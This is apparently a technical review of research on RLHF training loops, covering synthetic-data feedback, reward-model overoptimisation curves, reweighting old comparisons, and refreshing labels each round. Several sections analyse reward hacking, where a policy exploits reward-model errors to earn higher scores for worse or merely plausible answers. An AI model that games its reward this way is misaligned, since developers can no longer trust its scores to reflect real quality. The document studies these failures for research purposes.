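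They also prove that if the loop starts from p_ref and α is greater than (K − 1)/K, the policy stays within a fixed KL divergence of the original data. With two candidates and two thirds original data, that divergence is at most 0.69 nats, however many rounds follow. Zhao and colleagues show that the loop converges to a single end state under the same condition on α, and they bound the effect of a constant error. With two candidates, 75% original data and an error of 0.2, A's share can move by at most five percentage points. In the A and B example, it actually moves by less than one point.

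With 16 candidates, these conditions require α to exceed 94%, which leaves little room for synthetic data. This may be a limitation of the proofs more than of the method. In the limit of many candidates, Zhao and colleagues prove convergence for any positive α, provided that the original data include some top-scoring responses. In the example, just 10% original data would hold A's share at 79% indefinitely, instead of letting it rise to 100%.

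But the same 10% would also hold A at 79% if A really were better by 0.2 points. Original data slow down every change that the reward model favours, whether or not the change is right. They also offer limited protection against a badly wrong selector. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports image experiments in which a limited amount of real data did not offset deliberate corruption of the selection.

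### When the selectors disagree or change their minds

A refresh adds people to the loop as a second selector, because they judge responses from a policy that the reward model has already shaped. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar loop, in which an owner selects outputs and the model trains on them. The public then selects from the new model's outputs, and its choices join the training data. In their model, the owner and the public both choose by the Bradley–Terry rule with fixed rewards, training is perfect, and the share of original data shrinks towards zero.

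In this analysis, repeated selection has three possible long-run outcomes. If the owner and the public have the same favourite responses, the output collapses onto those favourites exponentially fast. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If they have no favourites in common, the output narrows to the owner's favourites, and the public only influences which of those remain. On this account, people who select responses after a reward model can narrow its selection further but cannot reverse it.

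This last result depends on how the public's choices re-enter training. If both selections acted directly on the policy, each with many candidates, a round would multiply each response's probability by e raised to the sum of the two rewards. The response with the highest sum would come to dominate, regardless of who chose first. A test with the small language model GPT-2 was inconclusive. The public preferred sentences of five or six words, the owner preferred shorter ones, and the average length settled at around four words. Falahati and colleagues give the owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so four could be either a compromise or within the owner's preferred range.

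They also prove an impossibility theorem. When the two sides' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can have all of the following properties:

- Some of the responses that are favourites of only one side survive, for each side.
- Both sides have equal influence on the outcome.
- The outcome doesn't depend on the starting model.

The theorem applies to loops in which the share of original data shrinks toward zero. If developers keep that share constant, every response remains possible, but the outcome then depends on which original data they choose.

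People's preferences may also change as they read a model's output. Wei and colleagues let the selector's preferences move towards the model's average output after each round. Without original data, whichever kind of response has a large enough early lead takes over, and the selector comes to prefer it. The errors in new labels from such a selector would not be independent, because earlier rounds would have influenced all of them.

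In a CIFAR-10 experiment, a selector who began by preferring airplanes drove their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and one who began by preferring cats produced mostly cats. With 90% real images in each round, both runs stayed close to equal proportions. Changing how fast preferences moved had little effect on how one class came to dominate, so the experiment is mainly evidence about repeated selection. The proof of a single end state requires a much smaller share of synthetic data than the 10% used in the experiment. Even with fairly weak selection (a sharpness setting of 1, where the experiment used 5), synthetic data must make up less than 0.3% of each round.

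### When more human selection backfires

In a training loop with one model and one fixed reward, more selection by people raises that reward. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that more selection can fail to raise the reward when two models train on each other's outputs.

One experiment used two image models trained on CIFAR-10, with selection favouring warm colours for one and cool colours for the other. Half of each model's training data was real and half was selected synthetic data, some of it from the other model. Adding 2,000 selected images per round to the warm model's training data raised the selected share from 50% to 60%. The extra images improved the warm model by the warm-colour standard when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. In a setting where the cool model supplied a larger share, the extra images made the warm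 model worse because they brought in more of the opposite preference.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that selection can backfire even when the selected data point in the right direction, because the other model's reaction can reverse the effect. Their numerical example is weak evidence for this because the link between the two models multiplies some deviations by −1.64 each time around, so repeated training would move away from the stable point that the example analyses. The reversal is still mathematically possible in systems that do settle. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two models converge if both use enough real data, and that the gap between their final alignment and that of models trained only on real data is then at most proportional to the synthetic share.

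The result matters for a refresh if the pipeline also takes responses or labels from other AI systems. Additional human-selected data can then reflect the preferences of people who were judging for a different purpose.

### What fresh data do in a copying loop

The best-known argument for fresh data comes from a different problem, training image models to reproduce a distribution of real images. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compared three training loops. In the first, each new model trains only on synthetic data. In the second, it also trains on a fixed set of real data, and in the third it gets new real data every time. They concluded that without enough fresh real data in each generation, quality or diversity progressively falls, and that the decline is noticeable within a few generations. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming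 Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) summarises the finding as showing that only the fresh-data loop avoids degradation.

Diversity can disappear when samples miss rare cases. Suppose 1% of real images show a rare bird, and each new model learns from 100 samples of the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 samples shows the bird. If so, a model that learns only from those samples will stop producing it. No later model can then recover it from synthetic data, though fresh real images can bring it back.

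The copying result carries over only partly to human preferences. In a copying loop, each generation learns from an imperfect copy, so information about the original data is lost. A frozen reward model loses no information because it doesn't change between rounds, although its judgements may fit the new responses less well. The copying result applies more directly if developers train each new reward model on labels from the previous one.

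Outside information can also come from a verifier. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) cites earlier work in which checking the synthetic data with a verifier prevented degradation, as fresh real data did. A frozen reward model can serve as the verifier as long as it judges the new responses correctly.

Fresh comparisons are also a weaker remedy than fresh images. A new real image is correct by definition because it is a sample of what the model should reproduce, but a new comparison is a person's judgement and may repeat the bias of earlier ones. If people compare only the current policy's responses, they also cannot discover a good kind of response that the policy no longer writes, as in Li and Yan's example, whereas new real data could contain it.

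## Simulated labellers: what happens when the comparisons stay fixed

There are theoretical reasons why a policy cannot improve forever against a frozen reward model, but they don't establish when the improvement stops in practice. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022, using a gold reward model in place of human labellers, and their curves are still the usual starting point. Researchers have since tried to keep a fixed set of comparisons useful for longer.

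### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues optimised against their small reward models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone, but the picked responses still follow a different distribution from the policy's own. The KL divergence between the two is

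KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.

With both methods the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain over the SFT model, in standard deviations of the gold score. A larger α means a steeper rise, and a larger β means an earlier peak. They chose these formulas after trying several, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. For best-of-n, however, they chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails very close to the SFT model.

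The curves are averages, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which the small reward model scored higher than the sponge and the gold model scored far lower. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

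With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve, α − β − β ln d, is zero when ln d = α/β − 1 = 2. The peak is therefore at d = 7.4, or 55 nats, with a gain of β · d = 1.48 standard deviations. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.18, the peak moves to 106 nats and the gain rises to 1.86. Because a 10% change in one coefficient nearly doubles the distance in nats, a safe distance in one pipeline is a poor guide to what is safe in another.

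After the peak, the share of the peak gain that remains doesn't depend on the coefficients. When d is m times its value at the peak, that share is m(1 − ln m) for reinforcement learning and m(2 − m) for best-of-n.

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Gain left, reinforcement learning | Gain left, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
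| Four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | Below the SFT model |

If the formulas hold, the harm is small for a moderate overshoot but severe for a large one. The distances in the lower rows may be well outside the range anyone has measured.

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose the small reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise. Selecting responses with high scores then favours those whose noise happens to be high. If both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, each point gained in the small model's score raises the gold score by only 0.75 points on average. This kind of error widens the gap between the two scores but never lowers the gold score. They attribute the fall in the gold score, and so most of β, to responses unlike those in the training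 data.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α in reinforcement learning was nearly the same at every size. Policy size mattered less. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiments included only these two policy sizes.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons during reward model training helped much less than adding new ones. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the test loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

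### What later work has revised

The curve also applies to methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 win rates as the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels, and recorded the highest gold score that each could reach. The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. By this rule, increasing the comparisons from 10,000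 to 20,000 would raise the peak gain by about 4%, and increasing them from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise it by about 12%.

They also prove an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)) )

Here σ is the spread of rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N random draws from a normal distribution is about σ · √(2 ln N) above the average. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the limit. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1, this threshold is 12 nats. It isn't a stopping rule for reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

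The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison is evidence only about the two responses in it. Taken literally, this assumption would rule out any gain on the new prompts that Aouad and colleagues used for testing. Their reward models did generalise to those prompts, so the proof doesn't really explain why the curve fits.

The experiment also varied the number of prompts along with the number of labels. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement presumably came from the greater variety of prompts. For the smallest reward model, ln M and its square root fitted about equally well, and linear growth fitted far worse. Both of the better fits imply steeply diminishing returns. Best-of-n selected among 8,192 responses per prompt from an unchanged policy, so it never went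 beyond 8 nats, much less than many rounds of training can cover.

A third revision concerns the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that, like early stopping, the penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not improve its gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Later experiments that update the reference model during training suggest that it does.

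### Reweighting the old comparisons in practice

Ackermann and colleagues applied their reweighting method in stages, retraining the reward model on the reweighted comparisons between stages. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers. An eight-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs from the SFT model and later judged the trained policies' responses against reference answers. Each stage covered 100,000 responses, so three stages matched the length of the standard summarisation run. Retraining the reward model twice increased the total computing time by 19%.

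| Task and policy | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The figures are win rates. The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of two to three points, and the other rows come from one run each. The large gain for Pythia 2.8B is partly due to a weak baseline, since DPO reached 64.8% on the same task. The chat gains are only three or four points.

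The method improves on standard training, but the reweighting may not be the reason. Ackermann and colleagues also changed two other things between stages. They reset the value network, an auxiliary model that predicts scores during reinforcement learning, and they moved the reference model for the KL penalty to the latest policy. They tested these changes separately on Pythia 1B summaries, with one run each:

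| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| Reset value network only | 60.0% |
| Moved KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between runs in the main experiment.

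The weights also look too weak to do much. The exponent of 0.001 makes them nearly equal, and Ackermann and colleagues limit them further by dividing each pair's new probability by a mixture of 90% old and 10% new probability. That ratio can't exceed 10, so no weight can exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair that has become e^100 times less probable still gets a weight of about 0.9.

Suppose the logarithm of the full weight is roughly normally distributed across pairs, with a standard deviation of 50. Using the full weights would reduce the effective sample size to practically zero. With the exponent at 0.001, the effective sample size is about 99.75% of the number of comparisons, so the retrained reward model learns from almost the same data as the original one.

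They defend the exponent as roughly equivalent to averaging the probability ratio over the tokens of a response. But for their 106-token chat answers, a true per-token average would need an exponent of 1/106, about nine times larger than the one they used. The choice of exponent also had no consistent effect. On a related Pythia model, two-stage training had win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% at exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 64.4% for standard training. If the weights were responsible for the gain, a thirtyfold change in the exponent should probably have produced some trend.

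The timing results are also hard to reconcile with that explanation. In theory, the reward model should be corrected after every policy update, but retraining it more often made the results worse. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the value network has to start again each time.

Alternatively, the benefit may come simply from replacing the reward model, rather than from reweighting the comparisons. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons may make somewhat different random errors, so the policy can't keep exploiting the same ones. Retraining with equal weights (an exponent of zero) would test this, but the paper reports no such run. Reweighting with the full weights worked in a toy problem, where each response was a point in a plane and the reward model was deliberately too small. The full weights become unusable for language model responses, which have far more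 dimensions.

Moving the reference may help partly because it loosens the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues found that lowering β in standard training also helped, but less than their method did.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that reward models often go wrong in sharp spikes, where a trivial change to an answer raises its score a lot. Suppose two similar answers differ by at most 0.1 points in true reward but by more than 2 points in score. If a share q of the policy's pairs are like this, the reward model's loss is at least 0.25q higher than a perfect model's. A policy that avoids the spikes therefore keeps the reward model accurate without any change to the model itself.

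They found that moving the reference led training to flatter regions, where small changes in the policy's parameters have little effect on the score, and that reward models were more accurate there. Penalising steep gradients directly gave higher win rates than a KL penalty, as judged by a GPT model. Their proof covers continuous actions and normally distributed policies, which language models don't have. Avoiding steep regions also doesn't protect against broad errors, such as a reward model consistently overrating long answers, because these errors don't create a spike in the score.

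Still, this fits Huang and colleagues' theoretical result that a more cautious training method can prevent some overoptimisation. The distance at which the gold score peaks depends on the whole training procedure, so a developer who sees quality fall may gain more from changing the procedure than from changing the reward model.

### Labels from the reward model itself

*Ultra-DPO* (2026) describes a reward model's scores on new responses as pseudo-labels that become more biased as the policy drifts. Training the reward model on its own scores seems circular. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, tried to make such labels more reliable by using agreement among the policy's responses.

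RLP-SPG starts from a policy that has already gone through ordinary RLHF. The policy generates ten responses to each instruction, and a separate language model groups those that mean the same thing. The method creates a synthetic comparison only if the largest group contains at least half of the responses. The preferred response is the highest-scoring one in that group, and the rejected response comes from another group. The method then retrains the reward model on the original and synthetic comparisons, and trains a new policy from the SFT model.

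An AI annotator agreed with 59% of the synthetic labels, compared with 56% when the reward model simply chose between two responses and 52% when the policy chose. The filter helps a little, but it also discards many open-ended requests, so the method often adds nothing where people's tastes matter most. In Lang and colleagues' examples, the filter rejected a question about which fruit would suit a fruit salad and accepted a request for synonyms of "tenacious".

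RLP-SPG raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model from 46.8% to 50.2% on 805 instructions when AI annotators supplied the comparisons, and from 55.1% to 57.4% when humans supplied the comparisons and judged the outputs. The human result is more relevant here, but its 2.3-point gain is smaller than the margin of error, which is about five points for a difference between two separate evaluations of 805 instructions. Lang and colleagues also took the baseline figure from an earlier paper, so different people may have judged the two policies.

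Length may also explain some of the improvement. The preferred responses in the synthetic comparisons averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the retrained reward model could have learned to favour longer answers. Judges who like thorough answers would then prefer the new policy, even if the reward model were no better at recognising quality.

When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method, it did worse than standard training in three of the four settings. On Pythia 1B summaries it averaged 57.1%, against 62.9% for standard training, with a standard deviation of almost ten points across three runs. It also trailed on Qwen summaries (72.8% against 80.5%) and Qwen chat (60.8% against 66.1%). It did better only on Pythia chat, by about two points. They had no public code, so some of the shortfall could be due to differences in implementation. But the method itself may also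 be a cause, because agreement among a policy's responses reflects what the policy tends to write, and a policy that has learned the reward model's errors will tend to repeat them.

### Adapting the reward model to new responses

MetaRM uses the policy's new responses without labelling them. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed that as training went on, a reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt. They took this as a sign that the reward model could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones.

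Each step of their method has two parts. The reward model's parameters θ first move temporarily in the direction that spreads out the scores of the new responses:

θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ)

J is, up to a constant factor, the average of σ(|difference in scores|) over pairs of new responses, and η is the step size. The method then computes the ordinary Bradley–Terry gradient at θ′ on a batch of old comparisons and uses it to update the original θ. The aim is to learn most from old comparisons that also help separate the new responses.

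The weakness is that J depends only on the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 0 and 2 give the same J as scores of 2 and 0, so the new responses give the reward model no information about which is better. It can learn the correct order only from the old comparisons. Similar scores may also be right if the responses have become similar, and by Dou and colleagues' own measure, ordinary RLHF greatly reduced the variety of responses across the test set.

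Researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for several rounds on existing human comparisons. People then compared responses from each round's policy with the SFT model's on 100 prompts, without knowing which model had written each response. The table shows how often they preferred each round's policy, with ties counted separately.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
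|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | – |
| Helpfulness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | – |
| Summaries | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

Three or four rounds of improvement on fixed human comparisons is encouraging, especially since humans judged the improvement. With 100 prompts, any one of the final declines could be due to chance. But performance declined on all three tasks in the last round, and did so at the same points when GPT-4 was the judge, so there is probably a limit to how many rounds help.

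It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to MetaRM. The best round beat ordinary RLHF on all three tasks, with people preferring it on summaries by 54% to 27%. However, Dou and colleagues chose that round after seeing the results, and the main experiments include no policy that went through the same number of rounds with an ordinary reward model. On held-out old comparisons, the MetaRM reward model was about as accurate as one trained the ordinary way, which rules out serious damage to what it had learned. But reuse depends on accuracy on the new responses, for which they had no human labels.

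R2M, a newer method, feeds the policy's internal states to the reward model during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports significant improvements with little extra computation. Like MetaRM, R2M gives the reward model more information about how the policy has changed, but not about what people think of the change.

### How far fixed comparisons can go

These methods do improve the policy, at least as measured by their simulated judges. Ackermann and colleagues extended one summarisation run to five stages. Standard training had a win rate of 59.7%, and the win rates after two, three, four and five stages were 68.6%, 71.7%, 74.4% and 74.9%. The gains shrank with each stage, as one would expect if the policy was exhausting the information in the original comparisons, although a policy can also level off because it is small or close to the best possible score.

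Ackermann and colleagues did not include a parallel run in which the gold model labelled the new policy's responses at each stage, so the fraction of the loss they recovered is unknown. A fixed-label method that reaches 75% would be an excellent substitute for new comparisons if those reached 77%, but a poor one if they reached 90%.

The choice of judge affects the size of the gains more than their direction. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, three stages still raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%, so the improvement is not specific to one reward model. In both versions, however, the same model labelled the data and judged the policy. The labels therefore had no systematic bias relative to the judge's own standard that the policy could exploit. With human labels, reusing the comparisons more efficiently would also teach the policy to write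 more answers that only look correct.

Simulated labels are also less noisy than human ones. Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of noise by drawing labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of them. The peak gain still grew slowly with the number of comparisons, but the curve fitted the results less well. They suspect that noisy labels need larger datasets to show the pattern clearly. A method that works with 278,000 consistent comparisons may have much less information to recover from 20,000 human ones.

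## Simulated labellers: what new comparisons in each round change

Collecting new comparisons in each round adds judgements of the responses a policy learns to write later, which a fixed set of comparisons lacks. Researchers can measure how much this helps by using a gold reward model as the labeller.

### Four rounds of new labels

Wolf and colleagues started from a policy with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. They trained a new reward model on the comparisons, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions eight times with different random seeds.

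Their KL penalty was very weak. With β at 0.0001, a policy 200 nats from its reference lost only 0.02 points of score. This let the policies move much further than a cautious developer would allow, which made overoptimisation easy to see.

The first-round policy was optimized against a reward model trained only on the SFT model's responses. The policy's gold score rose and then collapsed, falling below zero beyond about 200 nats. In the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model and trained against refreshed reward models kept positive gold scores even at large distances.

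The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score also narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Since there were only four rounds, the evidence for a plateau comes from a single round. The plateau could also reflect the limits of a small policy more than the limits of refreshing.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distribution of each reward model's scores with that of the gold scores. The two were most alike when the policy's responses resembled those in the comparisons, and they diverged again as the policy moved further away. They diverged in every round, but fastest in the first. New comparisons therefore seem to let the reward model work on a wider range of responses, though that range is still limited. However, the measure ignores which response gets which score,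 so a reward model could do well on it and still rank responses badly.

### Newer labels or more labels

By the fourth round, the gold model had labelled 4,000 pairs. An improvement over the first round could come from the new responses in those pairs or from the larger number of pairs. Comparing three ways of building the fourth reward model's training set helps to separate these two effects.

| Training set | Comparisons | Source of the responses |
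|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 1,000 | Third-round policy |
| Sample from every batch | 1,000 | SFT model and the three later policies |
| All batches pooled | 4,000 | SFT model and the three later policies |

The two smaller sets are the same size as the first round's set, and both prevented the collapse. Newer labels therefore help even when the dataset is no larger, although the result for the newest batch alone comes from only four runs. Newer labels probably help because the later batches include the bad responses that the first reward model overrated, and the gold model scores them lower.

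Pooling did better still, mostly between 50 and 200 nats. This advantage may be due to quantity alone. Training a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the SFT model's responses would have settled this, but Wolf and colleagues did not do so. Such a reward model might have done well, because Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size were little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. If the threshold is similar here, the first reward model was barely better than chance, and any 3,000 extra comparisons would have helped a lot.

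There is a theoretical case for newer labels too. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a version of DPO that collects a new batch from the current policy in every round. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy's responses cover those of the best policy, and let ε be the acceptable error in the policy's parameters. Ignoring constants, the number of comparisons needed is

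Fixed comparisons from the starting policy: at least C / ε²

New comparisons in every round: C · ln(1/ε)

With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is a million comparisons versus about 23,000. Each batch improves the policy, so the next batch compares responses that give more information about what the best policy should do.

The second formula can hold only while C is large compared with 1/ε², because random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that a weighted sum of known features can represent them exactly. In that favourable case, the only advantage of new comparisons is speed, but the advantage could be larger if the reward model is misspecified.

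### Keeping or discarding the old comparisons

Kim and colleagues need only the newest batch of comparisons in each round, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the batches. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues' proof requires every batch to be larger than roughly C, and a batch of 1,000 may be far below that for a neural network.

Restarting from the SFT model is another reason to keep old comparisons. A restarted policy first writes responses like the SFT model's and only later writes ones like those in the newest batch, so the reward model has to score responses accurately throughout the policy's training. This would explain why pooling helped most at intermediate distances.

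Pooling is also the usual choice in theory. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines online RLHF with a dataset that grows in each round. Adding new batches need not make the reward model less accurate on earlier ones. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), reward models retrained on a growing dataset kept that accuracy.

Wolf and colleagues tried to get the same benefit with less compute by combining the old reward models instead of the old data. They averaged the models' scores, averaged their parameters, or took the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest worked nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

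The argument for discarding old comparisons is that people's preferences change, unlike a gold model's. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes work on preferences that drift over time, in which giving old comparisons exponentially less weight kept losses within a provable limit, while standard DPO got worse. But if preferences haven't changed, reducing the weight of old comparisons wastes useful information. If each batch's weight halves every round, four batches of 1,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 2,650, and adding more batches of that size can never raise it above 3,000.

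Pooling can also slow the correction of an old error. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) needed four or five rounds of pooled new labels to curb an unwanted behaviour that accompanied good answers, and response quality then improved more slowly.

### Whether an overoptimised policy can recover

All the successful versions so far restarted the policy from the SFT model. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's policy, with a reward model trained on a sample from every batch. These policies overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When the policy was restarted each round with the same sampling method, it improved in every round.

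A compromise was to start each round from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final parameters. This improved results steadily on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

Wolf and colleagues blame the loss of variety that comes with long training. A formula from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, shows why variety matters so much. When developers replace one reward model with another, the early change in any feature of the policy's responses is approximately

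change in f ≈ κ · average over prompts of Cov(f, Δr)

Here f is the feature, such as length or correctness, Δr is the new score minus the old one, and κ reflects how much training has taken place. The covariance is over the policy's responses to the same prompt.

Suppose the new reward model gives correct answers one more point than the old one did. If the policy answers a question correctly half the time, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If it answers correctly 1% of the time, the covariance is about 0.01, so the new reward model's effect is about 1/25 as strong. If the policy always writes the same wrong answer, the covariance is zero. Even a perfect reward model then has nothing to reinforce, but a restart restores the lost alternatives.

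The formula predicts well over short periods. Wang and colleagues made their forecasts before training and correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent across starting policies. For the main features, the forecasts explained 82% of the response after 200 steps.

Recovery did work in a milder case from the same experiments. Six policies with 1.7 billion parameters had trained for 600 steps against a reward model trained on only 3,000 comparisons. The gap between that model's score and the gold reward had reached about 0.7 standard deviations. Each policy then continued training with each of three better reward models, which were trained on 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons. In all 18 combinations, the gold reward ended higher than when training continued with the old reward model.

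The largest dataset helped most. In the first three policies that Wang and colleagues analysed, after 200 steps with the model trained on 80,000 comparisons, the gap was 0.38 standard deviations smaller and the gold reward 0.27 higher than with the old model.

The better reward models had learned only from comparisons of SFT models' responses, with none from the overoptimised policies, so more comparisons of this kind were enough for a partial recovery. However, these policies had only stopped improving, while those of Wolf and colleagues had collapsed under a far weaker KL penalty. Continuing from the latest policy looks reasonable while its responses are still varied, and restarting looks safer once they aren't.

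Some developers routinely restart. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a model that operates computers, describes starting every round of supervised training from the same checkpoint, so that improvements carry over through the data without drift accumulating.

### Updating after every 64 choices

Wolf and colleagues refreshed the reward model between long training runs. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of schedule with much more frequent updates. The policy had nine billion parameters, and the simulated labeller was a larger reward model, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The labeller made one choice per prompt, drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so when two responses were close in quality it sometimes chose the worse one, as people do.

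They tested four methods, with choices arriving in batches of 64:

- Offline RLHF collects every choice on the SFT model's responses, trains one reward model and then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF stops every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. It trains a new reward model on all the choices so far and a new policy from the SFT model, which then writes the next responses.
- Online RLHF adjusts both the reward model and the policy after every batch.
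- Information-directed exploration is online RLHF that also selects which two responses the labeller compares.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. At that point, periodic RLHF had not had its first refresh, so it was still identical to offline RLHF. The online methods had updated the reward model about 300 times.

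Fresh responses probably account for a substantial part of this tenfold saving, since periodic and online RLHF both did much better than offline RLHF. The exact share is hard to determine because Asghari and colleagues give the tenfold figure only for the complete method and do not quantify each part's contribution.

The online and offline methods also differ in ways unrelated to fresh labels. Online RLHF generates 16 responses per prompt and trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, while offline RLHF trains it on random pairs. Online RLHF also uses a modified update rule that prevents a late collapse. Asghari and colleagues tuned each method separately, so the comparison between complete methods is fair. But isolating the effect of fresh responses would have required giving offline RLHF the same training procedure.

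Even the online methods rely heavily on synthetic labels. Only the reward model learns from the labeller's choices, as in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, so none of the policy's training labels would come directly from people even if people made every choice. After each batch, the policy also trains on 64 additional prompts that the labeller never sees. But the reward model is never more than one batch out of date.

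### Choosing which responses to compare

The effect of choosing pairs is easier to isolate, because information-directed exploration is otherwise very similar to online RLHF. It also gives the reward model a larger final stage, but Asghari and colleagues found that this did not improve the other methods. Most of the difference between the two online methods should therefore come from the choice of pairs. Asghari and colleagues describe the improvement as large, but again give no separate figure.

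The method adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each with its own prediction. Each network includes a random component that stays fixed during training, so the predictions differ where the choices collected so far leave the preference uncertain. The policy generates 16 responses to a prompt, which form 120 possible pairs, and the labeller sees the pair on which the predictions vary most.

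Looking for high variance is different from looking for near ties. If all 100 networks give response A a 50% chance of beating B, the variance is zero. The networks agree that the two are equally good, so one more choice would add little information. If half of them give A a 90% chance and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16. A choice between A and B would then show which half is closer to the truth.

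In one example, the prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection would waste some labels on pairs like the first.

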